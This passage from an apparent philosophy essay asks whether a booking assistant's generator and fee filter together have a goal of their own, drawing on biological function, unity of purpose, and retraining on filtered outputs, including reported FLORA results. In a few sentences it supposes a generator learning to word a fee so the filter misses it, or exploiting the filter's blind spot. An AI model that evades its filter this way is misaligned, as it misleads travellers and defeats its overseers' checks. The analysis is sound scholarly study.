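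The resampling filter similarly passes some proposals and triggers a new random draw for each of the others. By analogy, the assistant's offers would have the purpose of being free of hidden fees, or at least of those the filter can detect.

But González de Prado and Saborido require the regulator to be an integrated part of a self-maintaining system, so the rest of the system must help maintain the regulator. A bacterium does this by feeding itself. The booking assistant does nothing to maintain its filter; the company does that by paying for the servers and the staff. If any self-maintaining system is involved, it is more plausibly the company, which is partly funded by the commissions. The filter would then give a purpose to something the company does, not to the pair as an agent in its own right.

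They also accept that a regulator sets standards for what it regulates but not for itself. A filter that passes D malfunctions only by a standard other than its own, such as the company's reason for building the filter or the verdict of an auditor who can correct it.

### Unity of purpose

According to Okasha, we can go from the functions of the parts to a goal of the whole only if the whole has what he calls unity of purpose, a requirement he also defended in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A person has unity of purpose when their goals mostly fit together and their actions tend to further those goals. An organism has it when its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that organisms generally meet this condition, unlike genes and groups, which makes organisms the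 main examples of biological agents.

Some organisms are only partly unified agents. When a parasite called the liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging still benefits the ant, but its climbing benefits the fluke, which needs to get into the sheep to complete its life cycle. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy all sperm with a Y chromosome. This spreads the X chromosome but leaves the male with fewer viable sperm. Okasha says a biologist who treats such an ant or fly as a fully unified agent will not understand what it does.

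Whether the booking assistant has a single purpose depends partly on why its parts are there. If the company wants to make money for many years, commission and honest prices may both serve that goal, much as finding food and keeping warm both serve an animal's fitness. If a regulator forced the filter on an unwilling company, the two parts serve different interests and the pair is more like the infected ant, though the assistant could sell the same flights in either case.

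Okasha also points out that organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes and cells, which is why we can usually treat organisms as agents. The filter might be such a mechanism. In the resampling version it works well, since every traveller gets an offer without a hidden fee, and usually the better-paying one. In the blocking version, 60% of travellers get a refusal, which protects them but earns nothing. Unity of purpose therefore supports the new-objective answer better for resampling than for blocking. It would no longer support that answer if the generator learned to word A's fee so that the filter missed it, because the parts would then be working against each other.

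Even perfect unity wouldn't show that the pair has a goal in the sense of an inner state that represents an end. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say the bees do this because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha considers this a useful way to describe the behaviour's evolutionary function, but he doesn't think the bee really wants anything.

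### Retraining on what passes

The company can also remove the conflict between the parts by retraining the generator on the proposals the filter accepted. If the filter always blocks A and the generator learns to match the accepted proposals exactly, the generator will propose B 75% of the time, C 25% of the time and A never. Travellers get the same offers as before, but the filter no longer has anything to reject, so the company can switch it off without changing the offers.

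With an imperfect filter, the company might repeat the process. If the filter passes flight x with probability f(x), then after k rounds the generator proposes x with a probability proportional to

g(x) · f(x)ᵏ.

Suppose the odds of A against B start at 2 to 1. If the filter lets A through one time in ten and always passes B, the odds fall to 1 to 5 after one round and 1 to 50 after two.

Small errors grow in the same way. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects B 5% of the time and never rejects C. This hardly matters in one round, but after 22 rounds the generator proposes C more often than B. The company never wanted its assistant to prefer the flight with the lower commission, and neither the original generator nor the filter's instructions contained that preference. If the filter has a blind spot and never detects D's fee, however, retraining leaves the odds between D and B unchanged, and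 the generator keeps proposing D at least as often as before.

Retraining on the winners of a ranking filter has an even stronger effect. If the company uses best-of-two and trains the generator on the winners, the generator alone then behaves like the original pair. After a second round it behaves like best-of-four with the original generator, and after k rounds like best-of-2ᵏ. With the filter that ranks C first, five rounds are equivalent to choosing from 32 of the original generator's proposals, so the retrained generator proposes C about 97% of the time without any filter. Khalaf and colleagues cite several projects that train models to imitate best-of-n.

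#### Bringing the generator into line with the validator

Rodriguez and colleagues tried a related method on models that act as both generator and validator. They first had to deal with a problem in comparing the two. A model may rarely give an answer because the answer is uncommon, not because the model judges it to be wrong. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same event, but most speakers say "heart attack" far more often. So they compare how likely the model is to give an answer when someone asks for a correct one with how likely it is to give the same answer when someone asks for an incorrect one. The corrected score is

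log p(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log p(answer, when asked for an incorrect one).

This correction matters for inferring preferences from frequencies. Suppose that when someone asks the booking generator for an unsuitable flight, it names A with probability 0.75, B with 0.2 and C with 0.05. Dividing its usual probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) by these gives 0.8 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C. By this measure, the generator already ranks C first and A last, as the ranking filter does, and it offers A often because A comes up readily even when the request is for an unsuitable flight.

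The training method, FLORA, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. When the validator clearly rates one answer above the other, training pushes the generator's corrected scores toward the same ranking. The method also uses some answers whose correctness is known. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on following instructions, writing Python code and naming members of a category. They also tried a correction that takes less computation, which subtracts how likely the model is to write the answer without a prompt.

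| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | Best earlier method | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b | Correlation with validator | 0.355 | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b | Ranking of correct answers | 78.2 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Code, Gemma-4-31b | Correlation with validator | 0.224 | 0.490 | 0.763 |
| Code, Gemma-4-31b | Ranking of correct answers | 72.9 | 86.9 | 94.2 |

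The ranking measure is the percentage chance that the generator scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. On instructions, the earlier methods did worse than no training, so FLORA's gain over the best alternative was 6.9 points, compared with 7.3 on code. But for a Qwen model on the coding task, ordinary training on labelled examples reached 94.1, while FLORA reached at most 88.9. On the category task, FLORA did about as well as the best earlier method.

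The validators didn't get worse, and on code their accuracy rose by 14 to 17 points. A decline in the validator therefore can't explain why it and the generator agreed more.

These results show that training can bring a generator's rankings closer to a validator's standard. They are weaker evidence about a generator with a separate filter, because here the same model is both generator and validator, and training changed it in both roles. The method also trains on ranked pairs that include bad answers, not only on outputs that passed. Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues measured how the model scores a fixed set of answers, and don't show that the answer it would give first has improved.

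#### Whose objective it becomes

Retraining also changes the functions of the generator's parts, according to theories that base function on history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a newly trained language model represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them toward representing the beliefs people express in text and annotations. By similar reasoning, if the company keeps a retrained generator because it offers fee-free flights, avoiding hidden fees becomes part of that generator's function.

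The retrained generator may then have, on its own, the goal of earning commission from fee-free flights. If so, the composite has that goal too, but it is no longer a goal that both parts lack. The constraint answer is also trivially correct, because the composite has the generator's goal and the filter has nothing left to constrain. The objective is new only compared with that of the company's original generator.

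Many rules fit the accepted proposals, however, so the generator may have learned something narrower. To find out, the company could switch off the filter and wait until A's airline prints its fee openly. A generator that has only learned to avoid A will keep avoiding it, while one that pursues commission from honestly priced flights should put A first again. The company could then add a flight whose hidden fee the old filter always missed. If the generator avoids hidden fees in general, it should rarely offer this flight. If it has only learned what the filter lets through, it will offer the flight as readily as any other that pays the same commission.
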